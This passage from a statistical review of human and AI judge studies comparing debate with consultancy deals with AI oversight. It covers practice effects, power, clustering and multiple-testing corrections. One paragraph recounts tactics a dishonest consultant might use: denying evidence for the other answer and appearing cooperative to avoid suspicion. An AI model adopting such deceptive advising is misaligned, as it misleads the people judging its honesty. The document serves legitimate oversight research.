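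Feedback speeds up this learning, though Michael and colleagues note that judges in a real oversight system might not get it. Feedback also makes early and late sessions less alike, so their order matters more. A useful tip shared in a group meeting can change how every judge behaves in the same week, and having more judges does not average out a change they all share.

Fatigue has the opposite effect to learning, making judges worse in later sessions. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, sessions took about 11 minutes, so a judge who completed the average number under both protocols spent nearly three hours on them. Khan and colleagues spread their 47 test questions over four weeks, which gave judges time to rest.

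### How practice creates a false gap

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and judges' accuracy climbs steadily from 74% to 84% over a study. If all the consultancy sessions come in the first half and all the debate sessions in the second, accuracy will average 76.5% for consultancy and 81.5% for debate. Debate will appear 5 points better only because it came later.

The false gap does not depend on the two halves being equal. If accuracy rises by *b* points per session, the gap is

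*b* × (average position of the later protocol's sessions − average position of the earlier protocol's sessions).

When all of one protocol's sessions come before the other's, these averages are always half the length of the study apart. The false gap is therefore half the total rise, even if one protocol takes up only a quarter of the sessions.

Learning can also hide a real difference. If debate were 5 points better but came first, the two protocols would look equal.

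### The staggered conditions of 2023

Human debates ran from February to August 2023, while consultancy started only in June and debates with AI debaters in July. Michael and colleagues attribute the later starts to limits on engineering time, participant availability, and their own foresight.

If practice in one protocol helps equally in the others, this schedule favoured the later conditions. Suppose accuracy rose by 10 points between February and August, and each condition's sessions were spread evenly over the months in which it ran. The average consultancy would have come two months after the average human debate, which would raise consultancy's accuracy by about 3 points relative to debate. The true advantage of debate would be about 13 points instead of the observed 10.

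But judges may have to learn each protocol separately, and on average each completed about eight human debates and only about five human consultancies. If accuracy rose by one point with each session under the same protocol, the extra practice alone would favour debate by about 1.5 points. The table shows how each kind of learning would affect the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Observed accuracy | If practice carries over fully | If judges learn each protocol separately |
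|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate and human consultancy | 84% and 74% | True advantage of debate is larger | True advantage of debate is smaller |
| Human debate and AI debate | 84% and 78% | True advantage of human debaters is larger | True advantage of human debaters is smaller |
| Human consultancy and AI consultancy | 74% and 80% | True gap is slightly smaller | True gap is slightly larger |
| AI debate and AI consultancy | 78% and 80% | Little effect | Little effect |

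The last comparison, between AI debate and AI consultancy, is the least exposed to learning effects because both conditions began in July. But judges had spent months on human debates and only a few weeks on human consultancy, so they may have been better prepared for AI debate than for AI consultancy.

The participants were also learning to argue. In the meetings, they discussed how a dishonest consultant could deny that the story contained evidence for the other answer, or appear cooperative to avoid suspicion. Such advice would lower judges' accuracy in consultancy, so it may have offset some of the benefit judges got from the same meetings.

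Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model that accounts for who was judging but not for how experienced the judge was at the time. The model treats a judge's skill under each protocol as fixed from February to August, so it cannot separate the effect of consultancy from the effect of judging later in the year.

Adding the number of earlier sessions to the model would help, ideally with one count for all sessions and another for those under the same protocol, but the estimates would be imprecise because every consultancy came late in the study. A simpler check would compare the consultancies only with human debates from June onwards. If the debates were spread evenly over the seven months, about 66 of the 154 would remain. The standard error of the gap would rise from 5.4 to about 6.4 points, and a 10-point gap would no longer be statistically significant.

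### Consultancy first, debate second

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the judges completed every consultancy before the 51 of them chosen for the debate phase began judging debates. By then, these 51 had typically had six or seven sessions of practice in questioning an AI adviser. This practice would have worked in debate's favour, although fatigue would have worked against it.

Practice alone is unlikely to explain the whole 10-point difference in final accuracy. If accuracy rose steadily, practice would have had to raise it by 20 points over about 15 sessions to do so. The published procedure also has no step for giving judges the correct answer, and without that feedback it would have been harder for them to learn from their mistakes.

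The answers that judges gave before each session were only 1.8 points more accurate before debate than before consultancy, with a standard error of about 3. This suggests that judges did not learn much about COVID-19 from the earlier sessions, and that the selected group did not start with much more knowledge. But these answers do not measure whether judges had become better at questioning an AI adviser or spotting a weak argument.

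Rahman and colleagues' regression models do not settle this either. They account for differences between participants and include experience with AI, but they measure that experience by self-reported familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT, not by the number of sessions completed. Comparing each judge's early and late consultancies would be more informative. If accuracy did not rise over those six or seven sessions, practice would be a less plausible explanation for the advantage of debate.

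### No published learning curve for the main results

A plot of accuracy against session number would show how much judges learned, but none of the main results comes with one. Michael and colleagues average over all of a judge's sessions under a protocol, as do Rahman and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues pool the four weeks of their test phase. Carro and colleagues could not make such a plot because each person judged only once. The size of the learning effect in these studies is therefore unknown, and the 10-point rise in the examples above is an assumption.

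Small studies would also produce very noisy learning curves. If Michael and colleagues compared the first third of their human debates with the last third, each group would have about 51 debates. The difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so they could reliably detect only a very large improvement. Khan and colleagues' test phase included nearly 490 debates. Comparing the first half with the second would give a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of 10 points but not one of 3.

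Even an imprecise learning curve would be useful because other researchers could combine it with their own. Publishing the date and session number of every judgment takes almost no effort.

### Practice first, then a test without feedback

Much of the learning happened before the main test, during the weeks of training, selection and smaller experiments that Khan and colleagues ran. To reduce learning effects, they also withheld the correct answers after the initial training.

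This approach is expensive. Judges spent more than a thousand hours on the project at $35 an hour, earning at least $35,000, but only 953 of the 6,476 judgments, or about 15%, came from the test phase.

Withholding the answers slows learning but does not stop it. A judge can still notice that one kind of argument repeatedly fails under questioning, or get used to GPT-4 Turbo's writing style. Without feedback, a judge can also keep following a bad rule, such as trusting whichever debater uses more quotes. Because the researchers kept changing the debaters during practice, some of what judges had learned may no longer have applied in the test.

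Any learning that remained was unlikely to favour one protocol, because the judges worked under all four during the same weeks.

### Mixing the protocols within each judge's sessions

Khan and colleagues used a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. The table shows a small version for their four protocols. "Live" means the judge could ask questions during the session.

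| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Debate | Consultancy | Live debate | Live consultancy |
| B | Consultancy | Live debate | Live consultancy | Debate |
| C | Live debate | Live consultancy | Debate | Consultancy |
| D | Live consultancy | Debate | Consultancy | Live debate |

Every judge and every question appears under every protocol, so no protocol benefits from having stronger judges or easier questions. The researchers also randomise the question order for each judge so that no protocol systematically comes first.

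Randomizing the order of sessions leaves only a small error from learning. Suppose each judge has four debates and four consultancies in random order, and accuracy rises by 10 points from the first session to the eighth. Chance differences in order would typically create a false gap between debate and consultancy of about 2.5 points for a single judge, and about 0.6 points averaged over 19 judges.

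Researchers can reduce this further by fixing a balanced order, such as debate, consultancy, consultancy, debate. Both protocols then have the same average position, so a steady rise in accuracy affects their averages equally. But learning is often fastest at the start. If learning alone raised accuracy from 70% in the first session to 78%, 81% and 82% in the next three, debate would average 76% and consultancy 79.5%. Giving half the judges the reverse order would remove this false gap.

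Balancing the consultants' honesty within each judge is riskier. If judges knew that exactly five of their ten consultants were honest, a judge who had trusted the first five would have reason to distrust the rest. Khan and colleagues avoided this by assigning each consultant's side at random.

Mixing cannot remove carry-over that affects only one protocol. Suppose judges are right in 80% of debates regardless of experience, but in consultancy they are right 70% of the time if they are new and 76% if they have already judged debates. If half the judges complete all their debates first and the other half complete all their consultancies first, accuracy in consultancy will average 73%. The measured advantage of debate will then be 7 points, compared with 10 points among people who have used only one protocol. Researchers can check for this effect by analysing each judge's first block separately,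 but this uses only half the data.

The difficulty is that every protocol has to be ready before the main data collection begins. A team that invents a new condition halfway through, as happened in 2023, can still run new sessions of the old condition alongside it and compare the new condition with those sessions.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single case, which avoided carry-over between sessions and kept participants from growing tired of the task over several weeks.

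When each person judges only one session, every judgment comes from a beginner. Beginners might gain less from debate than practised judges do, because they don't yet know how to weigh two opposing arguments, or they might gain more, because they have not learned to distrust a lone consultant. Researchers cannot tell which from a single-session study. The design is also inefficient, because they must recruit and instruct a new person for every judgment.

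Order still matters within the session. Participants answered the same question before and after the debate, and thinking about it twice might improve their answers even without good arguments. But the consultancy group also answered twice, and its accuracy fell slightly, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point rise in the debate group.

### Using each story only once

Judges also remember facts from earlier sessions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, an average human debate revealed 3.5% of the story and an average consultancy 5.8%. The arguments also described much more of the plot. A judge who returned to the same story with a new question would therefore no longer depend entirely on the debaters for information about it. To prevent this, each participant judged only one question per story, and the group discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it.

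Khan and colleagues applied a stricter rule and allowed each story to appear only once across all their experiments with human judges. Together with their other filters, this left 200 usable questions. They used 47 in the main test, leaving 153 for the earlier phases. They could use 691 questions for their model judges, which do not remember past sessions. A long practice phase for human judges therefore uses up questions as well as money.

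One condition in the study by Carro and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over. Participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the published interval runs from 49% to 67%. A related debate might therefore not help at all, or it might help as much as a debate about the claim itself.

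The risk is harder to avoid with real-world topics than with fiction. Rahman and colleagues had judges assess a series of claims about COVID-19, so an argument about masks in one session could influence a judge's answer to another question about masks later. Researchers could give each judge claims on unrelated topics, but they would then need a much wider set of claims with reliable answers.

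## Deciding how many judges, questions and judgments are needed

A balanced schedule keeps practice from favouring one protocol, but chance still affects the result. The size of that effect depends on the number of judges, the number of different questions they answer, and the total number of judgments they make.

### The basic calculation

The simplest power calculation treats every judgment as independent. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate in 154 human debates and 74% accurate in 96 human consultancies. On that assumption, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 5.4 points, and its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 0 to 21 points.

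With samples of this size, a measured gap must exceed about 10 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, the measured gap would fall below that threshold in about half of all repeats of the same size, and those repeats would not reach significance.

For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. Significance requires 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 ensures that 80% of estimates clear that line. If the two accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and they differ by *d*, each protocol needs

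*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

judgments, where 7.85 is the square of 2.80.

| True accuracies | Judgments per protocol for 80% power | Judgments per protocol for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 79 |
| 88% and 78% | 218 | 292 |
| 84% and 74% | 257 | 344 |
| 70% and 60% | 354 | 473 |
| 85% and 80% | 903 | 1,209 |

Detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy takes roughly four times as many judgments as detecting a 10-point gap. A 10-point gap also takes more judgments to detect when accuracy is closer to 50%, because individual verdicts are then less predictable.

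Adding judgments to only one protocol is inefficient. If Michael and colleagues had kept their 154 debates and added only consultancies, they would have needed about 480 consultancies for 80% power. That makes 634 judgments in total, whereas a balanced study would have needed 514.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

If the true advantage of debate were 5 points, a study comparing 154 judgments with 96 would detect it only about 17% of the time. Only gaps above about 10 points would reach significance, so any significant result in favour of debate would be at least about double the true gap, and the average one would be about 12.5 points.

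Some exaggeration remains even if the true gap is 10 points. The half of the studies that reached significance would report an average gap of about 14 points, and the other half about 6. Readers who saw only the significant studies would overestimate how much debate helps, even if nobody had made a mistake.

A published gap is therefore a poor basis for planning the next study. A team that trusted the 10-point figure would collect 257 judgments per protocol, but if the true gap were 5 points, the study would have only about a 31% chance of detecting it. It is better to plan for the smallest advantage that would justify paying for a second debater.

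### When judgments share a judge

Two verdicts by the same judge tend to be alike, because a good judge is more often right on both. Let *r* be the correlation between two such verdicts and *m* the number of judgments per judge. Clustering then multiplies the variance of the measured accuracy by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

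The judge variance of 0.2 in Michael and colleagues' mixed-effects model implies that *r* is about 0.06. This is 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.29), where 3.29 (π²/3) is the variance due to chance in a single verdict under a logit model. With about eight debates per judge, the design effect is 1.43, so the 154 human debates carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. The estimate of 108 is cautious because *r* is on the log-odds scale. On the scale of right and wrong verdicts, the same differences between judges give a correlation of about 0.02 and a design effect of about 1.15.

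Clustering matters more when each judge makes more judgments. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 people, or about 45 each. If *r* were 0.06, the design effect would be 3.7, and the 953 judgments would provide about as much information as 260 independent ones.

This adjustment suits an estimate of a single accuracy or a comparison between different groups of judges, such as crowdworkers and trained annotators, but not a comparison in which the same people judge under both protocols. If one judge is right in 95% of debates and 85% of consultancies, and another in 80% and 70%, their accuracy differs by 15 points under each protocol, but both are 10 points more accurate with debate. The difference between the judges cancels out, so applying the full design effect would make debate's advantage look less certain than it is.

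### When judges and questions appear under both protocols

Judges differ in how much they benefit from debate, and these differences do not cancel out. One judge may do much better in debate than in consultancy, while another does equally well in both. Questions can differ in the same way. A second debater helps a lot when one quotation exposes the false answer, but much less when the evidence is vague.

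Let *s*_J be the standard deviation of debate's advantage across judges, and *s*_Q its standard deviation across questions. With *J* judges, *Q* questions, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ judgments under the two protocols, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√( *s*_J²/*J* + *s*_Q²/*Q* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

The last two terms are the ordinary sampling error. For Khan and colleagues' accuracies of 88% and 78%, these terms alone give a standard error of 2.4 points. Their design used 21 judges and 47 questions. If both spreads are 15 points, the standard error rises to

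√( 15²/21 + 15²/47 + 2.4² ) = 4.6 points.

The 95% interval for the 10-point gap then widens from about 5–15 points to about 1–19. Debate's advantage is still statistically significant, but its size is much less certain.

The spread of 15 points is an assumption, and it would mean that debate's advantage lies between −5 and 25 points for about two thirds of judges. The spread for judges may be somewhat smaller, since the extra variance that Michael and colleagues estimated in human consultancy corresponds to roughly 10 points. There is no comparable estimate for questions. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between questions in consultancy than in debate, but each question received only four to eight judgments under each protocol, so much of that variation could be due to chance.

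In Khan and colleagues' two main comparisons, the p-value was 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they questioned the models live. A 1% increase in the standard error would push the second p-value above 0.05.

Rahman and colleagues had more judges and more questions. Their 10-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points if all 896 sessions are independent. Allowing for variation among the 51 judges who used both protocols and among the 121 claims, with the same assumed spreads, would raise it to about 4.0 points, a smaller increase than in the study by Khan and colleagues. This calculation covers only chance and does not account for any effect of every judge doing consultancy first.

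### Why more judgments cannot replace questions

In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014), Westfall, Kenny and Judd explain why ordinary power analysis fails when a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as pictures, words or questions. Such an analysis treats only the people as a source of random variation. When the stimuli vary too, adding people raises power only up to a maximum below 100%, which depends on the stimuli and may be low.

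This is because every term in the formula above except *s*_Q²/*Q* shrinks as the number of judges and judgments grows. The table applies the formula to several designs, again assuming spreads of 15 points and accuracies of 88% and 78%.

| Judges | Questions | Judgments | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 47 | 953 | 4.6 points |
| 21 | 94 | 1,906 | 4.0 points |
| 42 | 47 | 1,906 | 3.6 points |
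| 42 | 94 | 1,906 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 47 | 47,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.8 points |

A thousand judges who each answered the same ten questions would give a slightly less precise result than Khan and colleagues' 21 judges with 47 questions, despite making ten times as many judgments. Each of the code-debate pilots at New York University had only four questions, so the standard error could not fall below 7.5 points however many people took part.

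Even with unlimited judges, 47 questions would give about 63% power to detect a 5-point advantage. Reaching 80% power would take about 71 questions, or about 18 for a 10-point advantage. A real study needs more questions because it has a limited number of judges.

Khan and colleagues could not have collected many more judgments without adding judges or questions. Each judge can answer a question only once, so their 21 judges and 47 questions allowed at most 987 judgments, and they collected 953.

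Whether to include the question term in the calculation depends on what the researchers want to claim. They can leave it out if they only want to know how debate performs on these 47 questions. If they want to make a claim about hard reading questions in general, they need to include it, because another 47 questions might have given a different result. Similarly, they need to include the judge term if they want to generalize beyond the judges in the study.

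In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015), Westfall, Judd and Kenny argue that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original. If new judges read debates on the same 47 questions, any peculiarity of those questions would affect the new results too, and could make a finding look more general than it is.

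Michael and colleagues checked whether the question strongly influenced the verdict. Two independent judges who are each right 84% of the time would disagree on about 26% of questions, and they would disagree less often if some questions were easy for everyone and others hard for everyone. The published variances imply that judges disagreed on about 30% of the questions that had more than one human debate, so there was no sign that the question had a strong effect.

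However, at most 48 questions had more than one debate, so the 30% has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The true rate could be as low as about 17%, and the question would then account for around a third of the variation in verdicts. The check is also only about difficulty, not whether some questions benefit more from debate than others.

### More judges or more sessions each

A team that has enough questions can recruit many judges for a few sessions each, or fewer judges for many sessions each. The table shows how many judges and sessions would be needed to detect a 10-point advantage with 80% power, using 100 questions and the same assumptions as before. Every judge does half their sessions under each protocol.

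| Sessions per judge | Judges needed | Judgments in the test | Sessions including 48 for training and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 1,400 | 3,080 |
| 10 | 75 | 750 | 4,350 |

Spreading the work over more people nearly halves the number of test judgments needed, because a judge's 40th session provides less information about debate in general than a new judge's first. But Khan and colleagues gave each recruit 48 sessions of training and selection before the experiments began. With that much preparation, the design with fewer judges is cheaper overall. Recruiting many people for a few sessions each makes more sense for crowdworkers, who need little preparation.

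The supply of questions may limit both designs. Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions, so a test with 100 would have left only 100 for practice and pilots.

These figures are approximations, and the formula becomes less reliable as accuracy approaches 100%. Simulating the study is more dependable. Researchers can generate artificial verdicts with an assumed advantage for debate and assumed differences between judges and between questions, analyse them exactly as they plan to analyse the real data, and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of simulations that give a significant result is the power. Repeating the exercise with larger and smaller differences between judges and between questions shows how much the plan depends on those guesses.

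### Faulty questions and the ceiling on accuracy

Michael and colleagues asked the debaters to rate the answer key on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 5 (definitely right). The debaters gave the middle rating, meaning that either answer was arguable, 10% of the time, and one of the two lower ratings 3% of the time. Treating the arguable questions as coin flips gives an estimate of about 92.5% for a perfect judge's score.

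Faulty questions make a real difference harder to detect. If judges can only guess on 15% of questions under both protocols, a perfect judge scores 92.5% on average, and a 10-point advantage on the sound questions shrinks to 8.5 points overall. The guesses also pull both accuracies towards 50%. If judges are right 84% and 74% of the time on the sound questions, the study needs about 407 judgments per protocol instead of 257. A clearly wrong answer key does more damage, because a debate that leads the judge to the true answer counts as a failure. Telling judges to choose the answer in the key reduces this problem but does not remove it.

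The accuracy ceiling also makes future improvements to debate harder to detect. If debate already gives 84% accuracy, an improved version can gain at most 8.5 points on the same questions. Detecting that full gain with 80% power would take about 220 judgments per protocol, and detecting half of it would take about 1,035.

Stricter screening of questions helps. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and had called answerable and unambiguous. They also read each question and removed those that did not work with two options, such as those whose answer was "all of the above". Their confidence-weighted groups of six judges reached up to 98% accuracy in debate, so very few of the 47 answer keys can have been badly wrong.

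Researchers should look for faulty questions before they see the verdicts. Michael and colleagues identified a bad question in 13% of the wrong debate verdicts and 4% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, which is about three debates and one consultancy. Removing only those four would raise the accuracy gap between the protocols from 10.5 to 11.4 points. But this would be unfair, because it would keep any verdicts that were right by luck on a bad question. Researchers should instead remove every question that fails the check from both protocols, whatever the judges decided.

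Carro and colleagues wrote their own pairs of true and false statements, based on sources such as NASA, and acknowledge that no domain experts checked them. They do not estimate the accuracy a perfect judge could reach.

### The plan behind the 2026 study

Carro and colleagues were unusual in publishing a power calculation. It was for an interaction, which tests whether the effect of the protocol differed between people who started with a true belief about the general topic and people who started with a false one. Five protocols and two kinds of initial belief made ten groups. Assuming a medium effect (*f* = 0.25), the study needed at least 200 people, or 20 per group, for 80% power. The final sample was 507.

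*f* is the standard deviation of the effect across the groups, divided by the standard deviation within a group. For verdicts that are right about half the time, the standard deviation within a group is 50 percentage points, so an *f* of 0.25 means 12.5 points. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of believer would then typically have to be 25 points above or below its average, depending on the protocol. Few researchers would call that a medium effect in a debate study.

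The calculation also provides little information about the comparison between debate and consultancy, which matters most for debate. If accuracy were 55% after debate and 45% after consultancy, a study would need about 390 people in each condition to have 80% power. This study had 92 and 80, so its power was only about 26%.

The main result instead comes from McNemar's test, which compares the same people's answers before and after the debate and uses only those who changed their answer. Of the 92 people, 23 changed, 19 to the right answer and four away from it. If debate had no effect, changes toward and away from the right answer would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be 0.0026.

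Testing the same people twice requires fewer participants because stable differences between them cancel out. If a quarter of people change their answer, about 194 participants give 80% power to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with nearly 780 in a study with two separate groups. But a gain between the two tests does not show that the second debater caused it.

### Correcting for several tests

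The published p-value for this gain is 0.028, about ten times larger, because Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. If a study runs ten independent tests and none of the effects exists, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 40%.

The Holm–Bonferroni method adjusts p-values when researchers run several tests. With *k* tests, they multiply the smallest p-value by *k*, the next smallest by *k* − 1, and so on, and stop at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. For example, suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04. The first three become 0.016, 0.045 and 0.06, so only the first two results are significant, although all four original p-values were below 0.05.

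The debate result is only narrowly significant after the correction. If two of the 19 people who switched to the right answer had kept their original answer, and the correction had been equally strong, the result would not have been significant. Significance also depends on which tests count as one family. An uncorrected p-value of 0.0026 remains significant after a correction for 19 tests but not for 20. Researchers should therefore name their main comparison and the other tests in its family before they collect data.

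Corrected p-values can also make a result look weaker than it is. In the experiment where people later discussed the case with each other, 127 participants first read a debate and answered alone, as in the main debate condition. After reading it, 21 moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. If their answers are treated as independent, the p-value is about 0.013, but the published corrected value is 0.118. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that debate worked in one experiment and failed in the other, although both showed a sizeable gain.

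The experiment with two language models in the discussion provides a third measurement, since its 105 participants also answered alone before and after reading a debate.

| When people gave the second answer | People | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Gain in accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a debate, with no discussion to follow | 92 | 19 | 4 | 16.3 points | 4.9 points |
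| After a debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 21 | 7 | 11.0 points | 4.1 points |
| After a debate, before talking to two models | 105 | 18 | 14 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| All three combined | 324 | 58 | 25 | 10.2 points | 2.8 points |

Of the three gains, only the headline gain of 16 points reached significance, and as expected, it is also the largest. Chance could easily explain the differences between the three, so the combined gain of about 10 points is a better estimate. The combined gain is also stronger evidence that accuracy rises after a debate, because it is more than three and a half times its standard error.

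However, these participants judged claims from only ten general topics. If the benefit of debate varied from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the combined gain would be about 5.5 points instead of 2.8, and the gain would no longer be significant. The solution would be to add topics rather than participants.

### Comparing two results directly

Carro and colleagues found a significant gain after debate and no significant change after consultancy. This does not by itself prove that the two protocols differ, because one p-value can fall just below 0.05 and another just above it even if the effects are nearly the same. Showing that the protocols differ requires a direct test of the difference between the two effects.

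After consultancy, 16 of the 80 people moved to the right answer and 18 moved away, a loss of 2.5 points with a standard error of 7.3. The gain after debate was 16.3 points with a standard error of 4.9. The difference is

16.3 − (−2.5) = 18.8 points,

and its standard error is √(4.9² + 7.3²), or 8.8 points. The p-value is about 0.03, so there is some evidence that the protocols differ. But the interval runs from about 2 to 36 points, and correcting for even one other test would raise the p-value above 0.05.

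This calculation probably favours debate, because the debate group started 10 points lower and had more wrong answers to correct. If we instead calculate how accurate each group would have been had both started with the same share of right answers, debate leads by about 12 points, with a standard error of 7 and a p-value of about 0.08. Comparing only the final accuracies gives a lead of 9 points and a p-value of about 0.24. Whether the result counts as significant depends on the method, so researchers need to choose the method in advance.

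In the same counts, 34 of the 38 people who started with the right answer (89%) kept it after debate, compared with 23 of 41 (56%) after consultancy. Among those who started with the wrong answer, about the same share corrected it under both protocols (35% and 41%). Debate may therefore work mainly by protecting people from a misleading adviser. The difference in the first group is larger than chance would usually produce, but such patterns are easy to find by dividing up data after the fact, so a new study would need to test this one.

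Two earlier studies also reported a significant advantage for debate in one setting but not in another. For each study, the table shows a test of whether the advantage differed between the two settings, assuming all sessions are independent.

| Study | Debate's advantage in the first setting | Debate's advantage in the second setting | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
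| Michael and colleagues | 10.5 points with human debaters | −2.1 points with GPT-4 | 12.6 points | 8.3 points | 0.13 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 15.2 points for mainstream judges | 4.7 points for sceptics | 10.5 points | 6.3 points | 0.10 |

Neither difference is significant. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate becomes more useful as debaters become more skilled. The difference they found is in that direction, but their results are also compatible with an equal advantage for both kinds of debater. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' data do not establish that debate helps sceptics less than other people.

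Testing whether debate helps some judges more than others, or works better with some debaters, takes a much larger study than testing whether it helps on average. When researchers split a sample into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' advantages from debate has twice the standard error of the overall advantage. Detecting a difference as large as the overall advantage therefore takes about four times as many judgments as detecting the overall advantage itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 16 times as many.

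## Repeating the study with AI models as judges

Much of the noise in a debate study comes from its human judges, who get tired, learn from earlier sessions and cost too much to recruit in large numbers. Language models can judge the same debates without these problems. As long as the model, prompt and questions stay the same, a study with model judges can be more precise than one with people. But changing the model or prompt can alter the result by far more than the published margin of error.

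### What model judges make cheap

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, code and questions about images. Four models acted as judges, and the project took about 5 million model calls, which would be impractical to replace with paid human work. Even so, each task had only 128 questions, so one judge's accuracy on one task has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

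Khan and colleagues used 47 questions in their main test with people and 400 with models. The larger set cuts the error from the choice of questions to about a third of its size. A model also keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it can judge the same question in both debate and consultancy, and the order of the sessions doesn't matter.

Researchers can also fix a model's settings, most importantly its temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Carro and colleagues set it to zero for the commercial models. This makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, although answers from models that run on a company's servers can still vary slightly.

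Another advantage is that a model can judge the same debate twice, with the order of the two sides swapped. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 60% of the questions and picks the first answer on the rest. Its accuracy is 100% when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Judging every debate in both orders gives an average of 80%, the same as if the judge had guessed at random on the rest.

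Kenton and colleagues point out that choosing the order at random gives the same average with half as many judgments, though with slightly more variation. In this example, the random order adds a standard error of about 4.6 points with 47 questions and 1.6 points with 400, so random ordering is usually enough with hundreds of questions.

### How much 75,000 decisions can show

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Both sets cover the same 100 claims, which come from only ten general topics. The model decisions are spread across more than 40 experiments with different judges, prompts and group sizes. A typical test of one model's response to debate used about 200 decisions, two for each claim.

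For Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, the change in accuracy after debate has a standard error of about 2.4 points if all its decisions are independent, and about 3.4 points if its two verdicts on each claim always agree. The standard error for the 92 people in the debate group is 4.9 points. The model's result is more precise, but by much less than one might expect from the total of 75,000 decisions.

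More verdicts from the same model on the same claims would add little. When Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels from three copies of the judge model to seven, final accuracy did not change significantly under any protocol.

### Debate helps some models and harms others

The same debates affected different judges in very different ways. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for people and for six of the eight models that Carro and colleagues tested. For these results, the models received no instructions about what to believe.

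| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −25 |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16 |

The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only two models. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, became less accurate. The other two small models also became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 22 of its 190 answers, 17 of them from right to wrong. The p-value for this split is 0.017 before correction for multiple tests and 0.068 after.

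The effect of debate differed by about 12 points between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, with a standard error of roughly 3 to 4.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only one of these models would have reached a misleading conclusion about the other.

A precise estimate for one model is therefore not an estimate for models in general. The average change across the five commercial models in the table was almost exactly zero. If they were a random sample of such models, the 95% interval for the average would run from about −6 to +6 points. Narrowing that interval would require testing more models, just as a conclusion about people in general requires testing more people. But models are not a random sample from a stable population, because those from the same company often share training data and methods, and new ones appear every few months.

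None of these models' results would have predicted the human result. One reason is that the models were already right 79.6% of the time on average before debate, compared with 48.5% for people across all the experiments. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points from debate but can lose far more.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. This lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%, but they still did not respond like people. Among people who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after debate. When models were told to hold the same belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

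These instructions may have caused part of the problem, because the model had to answer from the assigned point of view but also change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief might have been unconvinced, or it might have been staying in the role.

### Biases that repetition does not remove

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges. The judges favoured answers in certain positions, preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, and were overconfident. They also sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

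The position preference was strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In debates, GPT-4 Turbo's preference was about as strong as the human judges', so this bias is not unique to models. But GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would not catch these errors.

Balancing the order stops a position preference from favouring one answer overall, but the judge still ignores the arguments in some debates. Kenton and colleagues found that this preference was often stronger in debate than under other protocols, so it could make debate look less useful than it would be with a more careful judge.

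The preference for length affects which debaters seem persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4 Turbo rated debaters higher when their instructions asked for longer arguments. The researchers could not tell whether a higher-rated debater was arguing better or just writing more, so they rejected arguments outside a fixed range of lengths.

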